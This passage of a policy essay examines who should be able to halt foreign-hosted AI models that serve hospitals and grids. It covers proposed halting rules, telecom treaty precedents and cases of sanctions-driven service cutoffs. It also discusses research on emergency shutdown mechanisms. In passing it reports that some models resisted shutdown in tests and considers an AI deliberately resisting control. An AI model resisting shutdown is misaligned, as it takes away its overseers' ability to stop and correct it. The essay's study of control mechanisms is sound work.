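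One sensible division of authority would let operators stop using a model at any time, which Article 26(5) already requires them to do in some cases, and let the government overrule an operator that wanted to continue. An engineer who thinks an assistant is unsafe should not need a minister's permission to turn it off. But an operator that wants to keep using a risky model may be endangering other people's electricity supply, so it should not make the final decision. This division favours stopping, which is safe only if the operator has a working fallback.

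A government that closes a data centre at home can also cut off operators in other countries. If British ministers closed one under Clement-Jones's amendment, they could cut off an Irish hospital whose model ran there. Ireland could then object, on the same grounds as Virkkunen, that a foreign government had stopped a critical service without Irish consent.

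## The case for shared authority under rules agreed in advance

Anyone with the power to stop a model also has the power to leave it running, and each party has selfish reasons to misuse one of those powers. A provider may want to protect its revenue. Its home government has little reason to consider patients in a foreign hospital, and a dependent country may tolerate a model that harms only foreigners. Supporters of shared authority conclude that nobody should hold both powers alone. They would divide the decision according to the situation and bind everyone involved to rules published before any crisis.

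On this view, a Portuguese hospital and its regulator would decide whether to halt a model that gives Portuguese doctors bad advice. If attackers were using the model to break into power grids in several countries, the provider and its home government would act first and have to justify their actions afterward.

It helps to agree on the rules early, because governments don't yet know which side of a dispute they will be on. Britain imports American models but might also host the servers behind an Irish hospital's model, so it has reason to want rules it could accept in either position. This argument is weaker for the United States, which can expect to be the home government in most cases and would mainly be limiting itself. Chavez gives Washington a different reason to agree, which is that every visible cutoff encourages allies to replace American technology, and some will turn to China.

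### Chavez's rules for cutting off an ally

Chavez has drafted rules for the American side. They would protect allies and trusted partners that keep security commitments of their own, and would focus on systems whose interruption would affect the public, such as those in health care and critical infrastructure. His main terms are:

- Washington could cut off a partner only for specific reasons: evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach, stealing model weights, or similarly damaging acts.
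- It would normally warn the partner and give it a chance to fix the problem. It would also have to name the legal power it was using, so that nobody could pass the cutoff off as the provider enforcing its own terms.
- In a narrowly defined emergency it could move faster.
- It would try lesser steps before a full cutoff, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover to another system.
- AI systems that support essential public services would keep running even during a full cutoff.
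- If it restricted a whole model, and not a particular customer or country, it would have to justify the breadth of the order and choose the narrowest form that met the concern.

Chavez's last rule would have mattered most in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shut out every foreigner and didn't issue a list of approved organisations until two weeks later. Under the rule, he would have had to explain on the first night why he couldn't start with such a list and why it should leave out allied cyber agencies.

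The permitted reasons fit the June case less well, because most of them describe misconduct by the partner, and no ally had done anything wrong. The government's concern was a flaw in the model, which might or might not count as a "serious security breach". A determined official could also interpret the allowance for similarly damaging acts very broadly. Chavez wants a narrow definition of an emergency but doesn't supply one.

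Chavez would test the rules through the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial backing to selected sales of American AI abroad. Each deal would bind the US government as well as the companies. The companies would have to provide continuity plans, encryption keys that the customer holds, and a way to move to another supplier, and they could not withdraw these at will. If the terms work, Chavez wants Congress to turn them into law, because governments may not keep rules that rest on a programme alone.

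### Perez's rules for stopping and restarting

Chavez wants to restrain governments that can already shut a model down, while Perez is more worried that nobody will have a working way to do so. He would require every company in a position to stop an AI system to maintain the means of stopping it, and to use them when ordered. His incident data give this some support. In 35 incidents, an AI agent acting on its own caused harm and could have been stopped, but nobody had the means or authority to stop it. The technology was missing in 30 of them. However, half of those 30 involved vehicles, which have little in common with a hospital's software.

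No single company controls every point where the system can be stopped, so Perez proposes that the companies agree on a shutdown plan that binds them all before the system goes into use. The EU's AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with its suppliers, but those agreements are about complying with the Act and needn't cover a shutdown.

He would also let a supervising agency give emergency orders to the companies that supply computing power, host models or carry an AI agent's requests to its tools. No law in force does this. The agency could act only to prevent serious, imminent harm. In its order, it would have to identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and specify what must happen before a restart and who may certify that it has happened. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency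 showed again that it was necessary. Anyone affected could ask for a prompt review.

An expiry date would have changed the politics of the June order, which lasted 18 days. Perez doesn't propose a specific period, but with a three-day limit, Lutnick would have had to justify the restriction five more times to keep it in place that long.

A review is useful only if the operator has evidence. Perez would give operators the provider's records of testing the system, which only a regulator can now demand. If an operator produced credible evidence of danger, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. He also wants outside experts to have an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators the same access as employees and a right to publish, but these commitments are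 voluntary.

Giving more people the power to stop a system also gives attackers more people to impersonate. A forged order could shut down a hospital's AI assistant as effectively as a real one. Perez would therefore require companies to authenticate each command and check that the sender has authority to give it, using equipment that the AI system can't interfere with.

He expects some of these arrangements to fail. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Companies would also have to delay some irreversible actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles, so a person could still intervene.

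Perez writes mainly about how one legal system should organise a halt. He gives the emergency power to "the agency charged with oversight of the system", which doesn't settle which agency has it when a Portuguese agency oversees the hospital and an American one oversees the provider. Chavez deals with the relationship between the two countries but says much less about how to organise a halt, so the two proposals need to be combined.

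### The telecommunications precedent

Countries have already agreed on written rules for interrupting a service that crosses borders. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a treaty, lets member states stop private communications and suspend international services.

Article 34 covers individual communications. It lets a state stop a private telegram that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must immediately notify the office that sent the telegram, unless the notice might endanger security. A state may also cut off any other private telecommunications on the same grounds, without having to notify anyone.

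Article 35 covers something closer to cutting off an AI service. A state may suspend its international telecommunication service completely, or only for certain routes or kinds of message, whether outgoing, incoming or passing through. If it does, it must immediately notify every other member state through the ITU's Secretary-General.

The treaty shows that governments can accept a duty to tell one another about an interruption while keeping the power to order it. But the notice comes with the suspension, so it gives a hospital no time to prepare. Neither article requires the state to try a lesser step first, set an end date or keep essential services going, and Article 35 doesn't require it to give a reason. Under Article 36, states accept no responsibility to users, particularly for damages.

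The articles also don't clearly apply to a halt at the provider. A government that blocked questions to a hosted model would be interrupting telecommunications, because the questions travel over telecommunications networks, but ordering Anthropic to stop answering them would not affect the network.

Article 40 may be a more useful model for hospitals. It gives "absolute priority" to communications concerning safety of life and to the World Health Organization's exceptionally urgent messages about epidemics. It protects messages because of their purpose, whether or not the sender is from an allied country.

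### The G7 and trusted partners

The June order gave American allies a reason to ask for rules like Chavez's. Four days after the order, G7 leaders meeting in Evian, France, discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to diplomats cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The French government thought it dangerous to deny allies tools they needed to protect energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026). Diplomats called the talks "delicate and evolving" in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

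At a closed lunch on the last day of the G7 summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Nothing binding came of it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). President Macron told reporters he expected progress on broadening access within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

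The G7 leaders adopted nine statements, listed in Macron's *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), but none was about access to AI models. In their *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to assess frontier AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron also described a planned platform on which democracies would set common standards and share information about security, and said ministers would meet in September to finish the work.

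The talks don't seem to have changed who got access first. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick used the same phrase, "trusted partners", for the organisations that could use Mythos 5 again, all of which were American.

The scheme also dealt more with access to models than with halting them. Without rules about removal, a country might join a list of trusted partners and lose access to its models a month later. Chavez sees the talks as a chance to negotiate such rules, because the allies were asking for dependable access to American models rather than a way to do without them.

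### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have started much further apart. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI, but Washington at first issued no similar statement, according to the think tank CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By July the two governments were planning talks for September, the first on AI under the Trump administration, the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side and that China wanted technical rather than political discussions.

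In September the US government announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

A channel between American and Chinese officials could help with an attack that crosses borders. If a model on Chinese servers were breaking into American hospitals, American officials would have somebody to call, and Chinese officials could ask the company to stop the model, though they would have no duty to do so. The channel gives neither country a say in the other's decision to halt a model, and it doesn't include third countries such as Portugal.

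The US-China dialogue on AI may never cover cutoffs, and some of its supporters think it shouldn't. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for a modest exchange about technical problems such as cyber threats and unreliable models, and would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. They have a practical reason to keep it modest, since a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

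### Proposals for an international emergency shutdown

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop AI systems in several countries at once. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of AI development. But Perez points out that slowing development doesn't settle how to stop a system that is already running.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the tools governments would need in an emergency. They think a dangerous system that runs only in data centres would be fairly easy to shut down. They rated controls at the data centre, such as kill switches for chips, as ready to use, but said that controls built into the chips themselves lacked even working prototypes. A system that had spread to personal computers would be far harder, perhaps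 impossible, to stop. They also suggest research into switching off parts of the power grid, which would harm most hospitals more than losing an AI model would.

Chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed would make an international halt easier, but they would also create a risk for dependent countries. A foreign authority could stop a grid company's model by not renewing the licence, even if the model ran on the company's own premises.

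In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes matching the response to the severity and cause of the incident. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic interventions that governments and companies set up beforehand and can quickly reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. In the mildest cases they would stop a single system, and in the worst, several countries would shut down systems together. If an AI system were deliberately resisting control, officials would escalate step by step and not relax the restrictions until they had removed the threat.

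These proposals cover what to switch off in much more detail than who decides. Gruetzemacher sets the international politics aside but acknowledges that governments would have to either coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. An international shutdown would be far too blunt a response to a model that merely gives bad medical advice. But a danger spreading between countries would leave little time to negotiate, so governments that wanted a joint halt would have to agree beforehand on who could order it.

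### A faulty hospital model on a Friday night

Suppose nurses at a hospital in Porto notice at nine on a Friday night that their triage assistant has started ranking patients with chest pain as low priority. The model behind it runs in Virginia, and hospitals in eleven other countries also use it. Chavez's and Perez's rules can be combined into a rough timetable for such a case, though neither works through one.

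In the first hour the hospital acts alone. Staff stop using the assistant and go back to sorting patients on paper. The hospital reports the fault to the provider and the Portuguese regulator at the same time, as Perez proposes, whereas the AI Act would have it tell the provider first. The provider checks whether other hospitals have the same problem. It then switches off the triage function, or moves every hospital back to last week's version, and keeps the faulty version and its records as evidence, all before any government has had to decide anything.

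During the first day, the Portuguese regulator decides whether other hospitals in Portugal may use the model, and regulators in the other eleven countries decide for hospitals in theirs. The US government's role depends on the cause. If a careless update made the model worse at triage, the US government has no reason to intervene, because the provider has already dealt with the danger. If an intruder has tampered with the model and can reach other customers through it, the problem crosses borders, and the US government may order a wider halt under emergency rules.

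Chavez's protection for essential services is hardest to apply here. It could mean giving hospitals an earlier version or a different model and telling them when the change will happen, but it can't sensibly mean keeping a compromised model running because they use it. If the provider had no safe version to offer, the hospitals would have to work on paper records, so Chavez's rule has to be combined with Perez's duty to maintain a minimum service.

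The emergency order expires by the end of the first week unless the US government has shown that it is still needed. By then, the hospital and its regulator have seen the relevant evidence and can dispute it. The party named in the order certifies the repair, and the Portuguese regulator then decides whether its hospitals can use the model again, as European regulators decided whether the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service.

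Existing and proposed laws would work more slowly. Under the AI Act's reporting rules, a provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if somebody has died, and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a provider that challenged an American order issued on Friday night might wait until the following Friday for an answer, and the model would stay off in the meantime.

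### Whether shared authority would be too slow

Under the Porto timetable, one party can start a halt before the others agree, and the others then have a say in how long it lasts. This addresses the objection that an attack may spread while officials in several countries are still trying to reach each other. Circuit-breakers can be faster still, because people choose the threshold in advance and don't have to make a decision during the attack.

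This reply relies too heavily on the word "emergency". The US government would surely have called the June flaw an emergency, and under Chavez's rules that might have let it skip the warning. A short expiry date is the better safeguard, because it works even when the government has described the danger wrongly. But it doesn't help a hospital during the first few days, when a sudden shutdown can do its damage.

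### Deadlock

If several parties share a decision, they may fail to make it. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a group to contain it. One participant said afterwards that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The group relied on goodwill, and there may be less of that when the parties include rival governments.

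The usual way to avoid deadlock is to agree in advance on what happens if the parties disagree. If the danger is confined to one country, that country's decision could stand. If it crosses borders, the halt could stay in place for a few days while an independent reviewer examines the evidence. Someone would still have to appoint a reviewer both governments trust, and neither Chavez nor Perez proposes an international reviewer.

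A default rule also can't make the parties equal. Portugal can disconnect its own hospitals from a model hosted in Virginia, but it can't keep that model running if Washington orders a halt. The rules could oblige Washington to give reasons and offer a substitute. Portugal would have a right to object, but in practice it couldn't block the halt.

### Countries outside the alliance

Chavez would protect only allies and trusted partners, so a hospital in any other country could still lose its model without warning. Macron's platform is for democracies. Kenya, India, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea took part in the Evian summit as partner countries, but that didn't make them trusted partners for access to American models.

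China has offered these countries an alternative. While the G7 was discussing access, China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation, as Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*. A month later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Chavez's warning about allies turning to China applies at least as strongly to the countries his rules leave out.

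He has a fair reason for leaving some of them out. The United States is unlikely to promise advance warning to a government that might use the time to steal a model or pass it to a hostile army. That risk is a reason to withhold notice and evidence from certain governments, but it is a much weaker reason to switch off a hospital. Washington could reserve the procedural rights for partners and still protect life-critical systems in every country, much as Article 40 of the ITU Constitution does for urgent messages. It would need to check that an account really belonged to a hospital, and could limit the protected service to what the hospital needs for its patients.

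## Whether the power to cut off service is used to coerce

Chavez's rules and the G7's talks about trusted partners both respond to a fear that Washington will use American technology to force concessions from other governments. It is easier to show that a government could do this than to show that it does. *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), explains what makes it possible.

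### What makes a chokepoint

They explain that businesses tend to join the network others already use, so traffic collects at a few hubs. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, grew from serving about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that built SWIFT wanted cheaper and safer messages, but they also created a single point from which a government could shut a bank out of most international payments.

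Farrell and Newman call the power to cut others off from a network hub the chokepoint effect. A government can exploit it if users can't easily bypass the hub, if the hub is within its jurisdiction, and if it has laws and agencies that can order the hub to cut somebody off. Oil markets don't meet these conditions because there are too many sellers for any one of them to control access. SWIFT is a chokepoint, but its headquarters are near Brussels, so the United States has needed European cooperation to use it this way. The big American internet companies were within US jurisdiction, but in 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States lacked the laws and agencies to make them cut other countries off.

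A government also needs a reason to use a chokepoint. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". By that definition, a government that closes a hub only because it thinks the hub is dangerous is not weaponizing interdependence, even if foreign users suffer just as much.

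### How far AI models fit the theory

Frontier models clearly meet the condition about jurisdiction. A few firms in the United States and China make them, and the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The June 2026 order suggests that Washington has also found the legal means it lacked in 2019, although its use of export law has never survived a court challenge.

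An AI model may be easier for users to replace than SWIFT. A bank can't leave SWIFT on its own because other banks would still use it, but a hospital can change its AI model without persuading other hospitals to do the same. The US government could also cut off other American suppliers, but China is unlikely to join in, and Chinese companies publish open-weight models that the hospital could use instead.

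The substitutes are still weaker for some work. In government tests that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network intrusion, while the leading American models completed 28.5. The test measured the ability to attack, but defenders also need to find weaknesses. An American cutoff would therefore give Washington the most leverage over foreign cyber-defenders, and much less over a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes. Its leverage over both would shrink as they found alternatives.

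### The International Criminal Court

The best-known cutoff involved the email of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and in February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions over the court's work. The US government then sanctioned Khan, which barred American companies from serving him. He lost his Microsoft email address and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to an Associated Press report reposted by Nexa (2025), an Italian research centre. He also lost the use of his British bank accounts.

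Who disconnected Khan is still disputed. Microsoft told the Danish press that it had been in touch with the court throughout and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, made the same point to Politico. Both denials concerned the court as a whole, but Khan had still lost his account.

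On 10 February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further and told British MPs that it was "the ICC's decision" to disconnect Khan (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, though it maintains that the court decides which of its users have access (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*). Chavez writes that the correction followed reports that Microsoft had warned the court it would lose service entirely unless it cut Khan off. If those reports are right, the court may have disconnected Khan itself, but Microsoft left it little choice.

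Reuters reported in December 2025 that American officials wanted the International Criminal Court to amend its founding treaty so that it could not prosecute Trump, and were threatening to sanction the whole court. The United States sanctioned the court on 9 October 2026, having already sanctioned 17 persons under the 2025 order, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) describes the terms as a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters.

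The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, announced exemptions, called general licences, at the same time in *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). One of them covers certain dealings in telecommunications and business software, according to Mr. Sanctions. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) relays a Dutch newspaper report that this licence lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, with no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its account calls for some caution, but OFAC's notice confirms that the licence exists.

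By then the court was already trying to leave its American suppliers. In September it decided to give up all systems owned by companies under American jurisdiction, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews (*Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США*, 2026). Ten days later the same outlet reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and secure-email company, had dropped its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions (*Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом*, 2026), so avoiding American suppliers did not fully protect the court from American pressure.

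It is uncertain how much Microsoft still does for the court. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), a very brief report from 24 September, states that the company ended its work there because of US restrictions. But the licence issued two weeks later would have allowed at least some of that work to continue.

### Nayara Energy and MBaer

Nayara Energy's case is closer to critical infrastructure. The company runs one of India's largest oil refineries and more than 6,000 filling stations, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. Four days later, Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams messaging, without notice according to Nayara.

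India doesn't apply EU sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and argued that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to act. Microsoft restored the service about eight days after suspending it, before the judge had ruled, and said it was discussing with the EU how to keep the service running. Microsoft had some reason to be cautious, because its European subsidiaries and staff must obey EU sanctions. But its quick reversal suggests that the law did not clearly require the suspension. Nayara had an advantage that many operators would lack, because Microsoft has a large business in India and could not easily ignore an Indian court.

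The Swiss bank MBaer collapsed under the threat of a US measure that never took effect. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, which would have cut it off from dollar payments. MBaer was already appealing against a Swiss order that revoked its licence. Chavez recounts that the bank withdrew its appeal and went into liquidation the day after the American proposal. A bank can normally object to such a proposal before it becomes final, but that right is of little use to a bank that can't survive the wait. The Swiss order complicates the case, because MBaer might have lost its appeal anyway.

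### Huawei and Kaspersky

Washington has phased in other restrictions. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. Days later it issued a temporary licence so that existing networks and phones could keep receiving support and updates. The department renewed the licence several times before letting it lapse in August 2020. The licence protected, among others, rural American phone companies that had bought Huawei's equipment.

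The United States was the dependent country in the case of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used a separate power over risky foreign technology to ban Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans, because it feared that the Russian government could exploit the software. New sales had to stop in July, but existing customers could receive updates until 29 September, which gave them about a hundred days to find a replacement. This was a halt but not a cutoff, because Washington was removing a foreign product from its own market. It resembles Italy's order against DeepSeek more than the June order against Anthropic.

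Chavez points out that in both cases officials chose to ease the restriction, and no rule required them to. They could also have given users no time at all.

### Sorting the cases

Cutoffs have different purposes, although politicians call almost any of them a "kill switch". A government may want to punish a named person or company, extract a concession from another government, or withdraw a product it thinks is dangerous. A company may also drop a customer out of excessive caution, when the law doesn't clearly require it to. Only the attempt to extract a concession is coercion of a country in the ordinary sense.

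| Case | Who acted, and under what power | Notice | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's email, 2025 | US government, sanctions | Microsoft and the court were in contact | Punishment of a named target |
| The ICC, 2026 | US government, sanctions | Six-month ultimatum | Pressure for a concession |
| ProcoliX, 2026 | The company, without an order | Not reported | Company caution |
| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, after an EU sanctions listing | None, according to Nayara | Company caution |
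| MBaer, 2026 | US Treasury, proposed ban on accounts | Published as a proposal | Punishment of a named target |
| Huawei, 2019 | US Commerce Department, export controls | None, then about 15 months of licences | Punishment of a named target |
| Kaspersky, 2024 | US Commerce Department, foreign technology rules | About 100 days for updates | Withdrawal for safety |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | US Commerce Department, export controls | Reportedly 90 minutes | Withdrawal for safety |

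A provider can also disable services to enforce its own terms, a case that fits none of these groups. Microsoft (2025) did this with some of the services it provided to Israel's defence ministry.

Several of the labels are debatable. The sanctions on Khan, the prosecutor, punished him but also warned his colleagues, and the later demand on the court makes it hard to believe that Washington only wanted to punish him. The court is also not a government, so even its case is an imperfect example of pressure on one. Huawei began as a national security case, but within days of the listing Trump said the company could form part of a trade deal with China, which suggests he saw the listing as a bargaining chip.

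The June order is the most important case to classify correctly. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a kill switch. Christakis, who reports Latombe's view, thinks the evidence points the other way. American officials reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, which would make little sense as a way to pressure Europe. Christakis also cites a New York Times report that some officials later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. If they were right, the order would have been a mistake about safety rather than an attempt at coercion.

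His argument is weaker for the order's last few days, when Washington let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again before allied governments could. Even so, no public account describes Washington demanding anything from a foreign government in return for access. If the order punished anyone, the more likely target was Anthropic, which was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

### Whether the fears are overblown

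Reiners argues that Europe's fear of a kill switch is overblown. He sees the June order as a panicked response to the reported flaw, and says a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has "less self-destructive ways" than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them. He also points out that in 2025 the administration relaxed controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China because it thought restricting China's supply would give the market to Huawei.

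Farrell and Newman's theory supports his view of the drawbacks. They expected governments that feared being cut off to build alternatives. They cited China, which began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips after the United States barred American companies from supplying its firm ZTE. Losing allies as customers is riskier, because European countries are among the few that could build rival networks. The software exemption for the ICC fits this pattern, since Washington let American companies keep serving the court even while trying to break its resistance. According to Sputnik, a State Department spokesperson said that sanctions often include exemptions that suit American economic and security interests.

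Milward made a similar argument to British MPs in February 2026, saying there was little case for cutting off an ally that buys so much American technology, but they were not convinced. Liam Byrne, who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, replied that the Americans had been "threatening to invade Greenland". Another MP, Charlie Maynard, had reminded Milward that in January Trump threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs over the island before backing down. Trump made that threat even though tariffs also hurt American buyers.

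But the Greenland dispute also gives Reiners some support. Trump badly wanted a concession from countries that depend heavily on American cloud services, and he publicly threatened tariffs but left their cloud services alone. Byrne accepted that tariffs were the current weapon of choice, but asked who could say that suspending cloud services wouldn't be next.

### Threats that work without a cutoff

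The main reply to Reiners is that a threat can succeed without being carried out. MBaer gave up its appeal a day after a proposal, and ProcoliX left the ICC before the United States had sanctioned the court. Drezner argued in 2003 that many attempts at economic coercion end at the threat stage, and that these tend to win larger concessions than imposed sanctions do. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before it is harmed. A list of completed cutoffs would therefore miss many successful threats.

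Such threats are more effective because companies are cautious. If the suppliers of a bank or a court leave on their own, the government doesn't have to name each one in an order and defend that order before a judge. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), an interview with the scholar Benjamin Thorne, raises the possibility that the administration sees the ICC as an "institutional pilot". If the method works there, officials could try it on other institutions.

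This reply is hard to test because almost any evidence fits it. If Washington cuts off a service, that counts as coercion, and if it doesn't, the threat is assumed to have worked. To be persuasive, the argument needs cases in which a government changed its policy after a threat.

The closest example of such coercion involves Ukraine. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators seeking a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, which Elon Musk denied. In March the United States did cut off a digital service to a friendly government when it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images through an American government programme. It also paused intelligence sharing. It restored both after Ukraine made a concession by accepting an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

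The example shows that Washington will put pressure on a friend in this way, but Ukraine was at war, heavily dependent on American aid and receiving the images at American expense. Cutting off Ukraine cost American companies very little, while cutting off Germany's hospitals or banks would cost them a great deal, so the Ukrainian case doesn't weaken that part of Reiners's argument. The danger is probably greater for a small country that brings the providers little revenue.

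### When economic pressure is unlawful

Even deliberate pressure of this kind is often legal. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that intervention in another state's affairs is unlawful when it uses coercion over matters that state is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

In the 1980s, the United States stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that none of these measures broke the customary rule against intervention, because a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. But it found that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship between the two countries. On that reasoning, a dependent country has a much stronger case against a cutoff if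 it already has a treaty that promises continued service.

A 1970 declaration of the UN General Assembly goes further than the judges did and condemns the use of economic measures to make another state give up its sovereign rights, but such declarations are not binding in themselves. A sudden cutoff that disabled a power grid would put far more pressure on a country than lost sugar sales, so a court might rule differently. The home government could also defend a cutoff as a countermeasure, a proportionate response to an earlier breach of international law by the dependent country.

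The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, defines coercion more broadly. It covers a foreign government that applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The EU can respond with tariffs or with restrictions on services and public contracts. The June order would probably not qualify, because Washington made no known demand of a European government. A threat to withdraw American models unless the EU weakened its AI Act would qualify far more clearly, even if nobody carried it out.

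### What evidence would settle it

The strongest evidence of coercion would be a document or testimony linking the return of a service to a concession unrelated to the danger. For the June order, the most useful records would be those of why allied cyber agencies had to wait after American companies regained access. Evidence that the Commerce Department was still checking the allies' security would support Christakis, while evidence that officials mentioned the models when discussing trade or defence spending with those governments would support Latombe.

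Evidence of private threats is harder to get because both sides may want to hide them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already publish figures on government demands for customers' data, and they could do the same for government orders and informal requests to suspend foreign customers. A low count over several years of serious disputes between Washington and its allies would be good evidence that Reiners is right, although it would miss threats that officials made directly to another government.

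The ICC will provide an earlier test. Its six months end in April 2027, and the Treasury can withdraw the software licence at any time. If the court refuses to give way and the Treasury then withdraws the licence, it will be hard to argue that American officials consider cutting off software too self-destructive to use.

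## Whether the power to halt makes infrastructure safer

Dependent countries might accept some risk of coercion if the power to halt a foreign model clearly made their hospitals and power grids safer. The safety benefit depends on how much harm a halt would prevent and how much it would cause. There is some evidence about how often people stop harmful AI systems, but very little about whether stopping them did more good than harm.

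### What makes a halt credible

A halt can limit harm already under way. It can also give investigators time to study a fault without worrying about what the model is doing meanwhile. A provider that knows somebody can stop its model has a reason to fix faults early.

Regulators of other technologies have used this kind of power to get faults fixed. Perez writes that after two battery incidents in January 2013, American regulators grounded Boeing's 787 and let it fly again only once airlines had modified the battery system. A recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023 took no cars off the road, because the company added alerts and restrictions through a software update. In June 2026 Anthropic trained its new classifier while Fable 5 was offline. But in each case the fix came after a regulator had acted, so these examples are weaker evidence that the threat of a halt alone makes companies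 act early. The threat could also backfire, because a provider that expects a shutdown has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw.

A halt is credible if the mechanism works, people have practised using it, whoever holds the power is willing to use it, and the consequences of stopping are tolerable. Barnett and colleagues stress that governments must develop the technical means to halt a model before they need them. Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, so the mechanism shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation.

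Even a simple stop mechanism fails if nobody thinks to use it. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit worker stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. These are only two incidents on one escalator, but they suggest that reminding people about a stop button can matter as much as installing it.

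People may also know what to do and still not do it. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and try again, but according to a 2017 study that Perez cites, they do so only about 3 per cent of the time. An official deciding whether to switch off a model in thousands of hospitals would have stronger reasons to hesitate. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. A good fallback protects patients during a halt and, if he is right, also makes the threat of one more believable.

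### Perez's study of AI incidents

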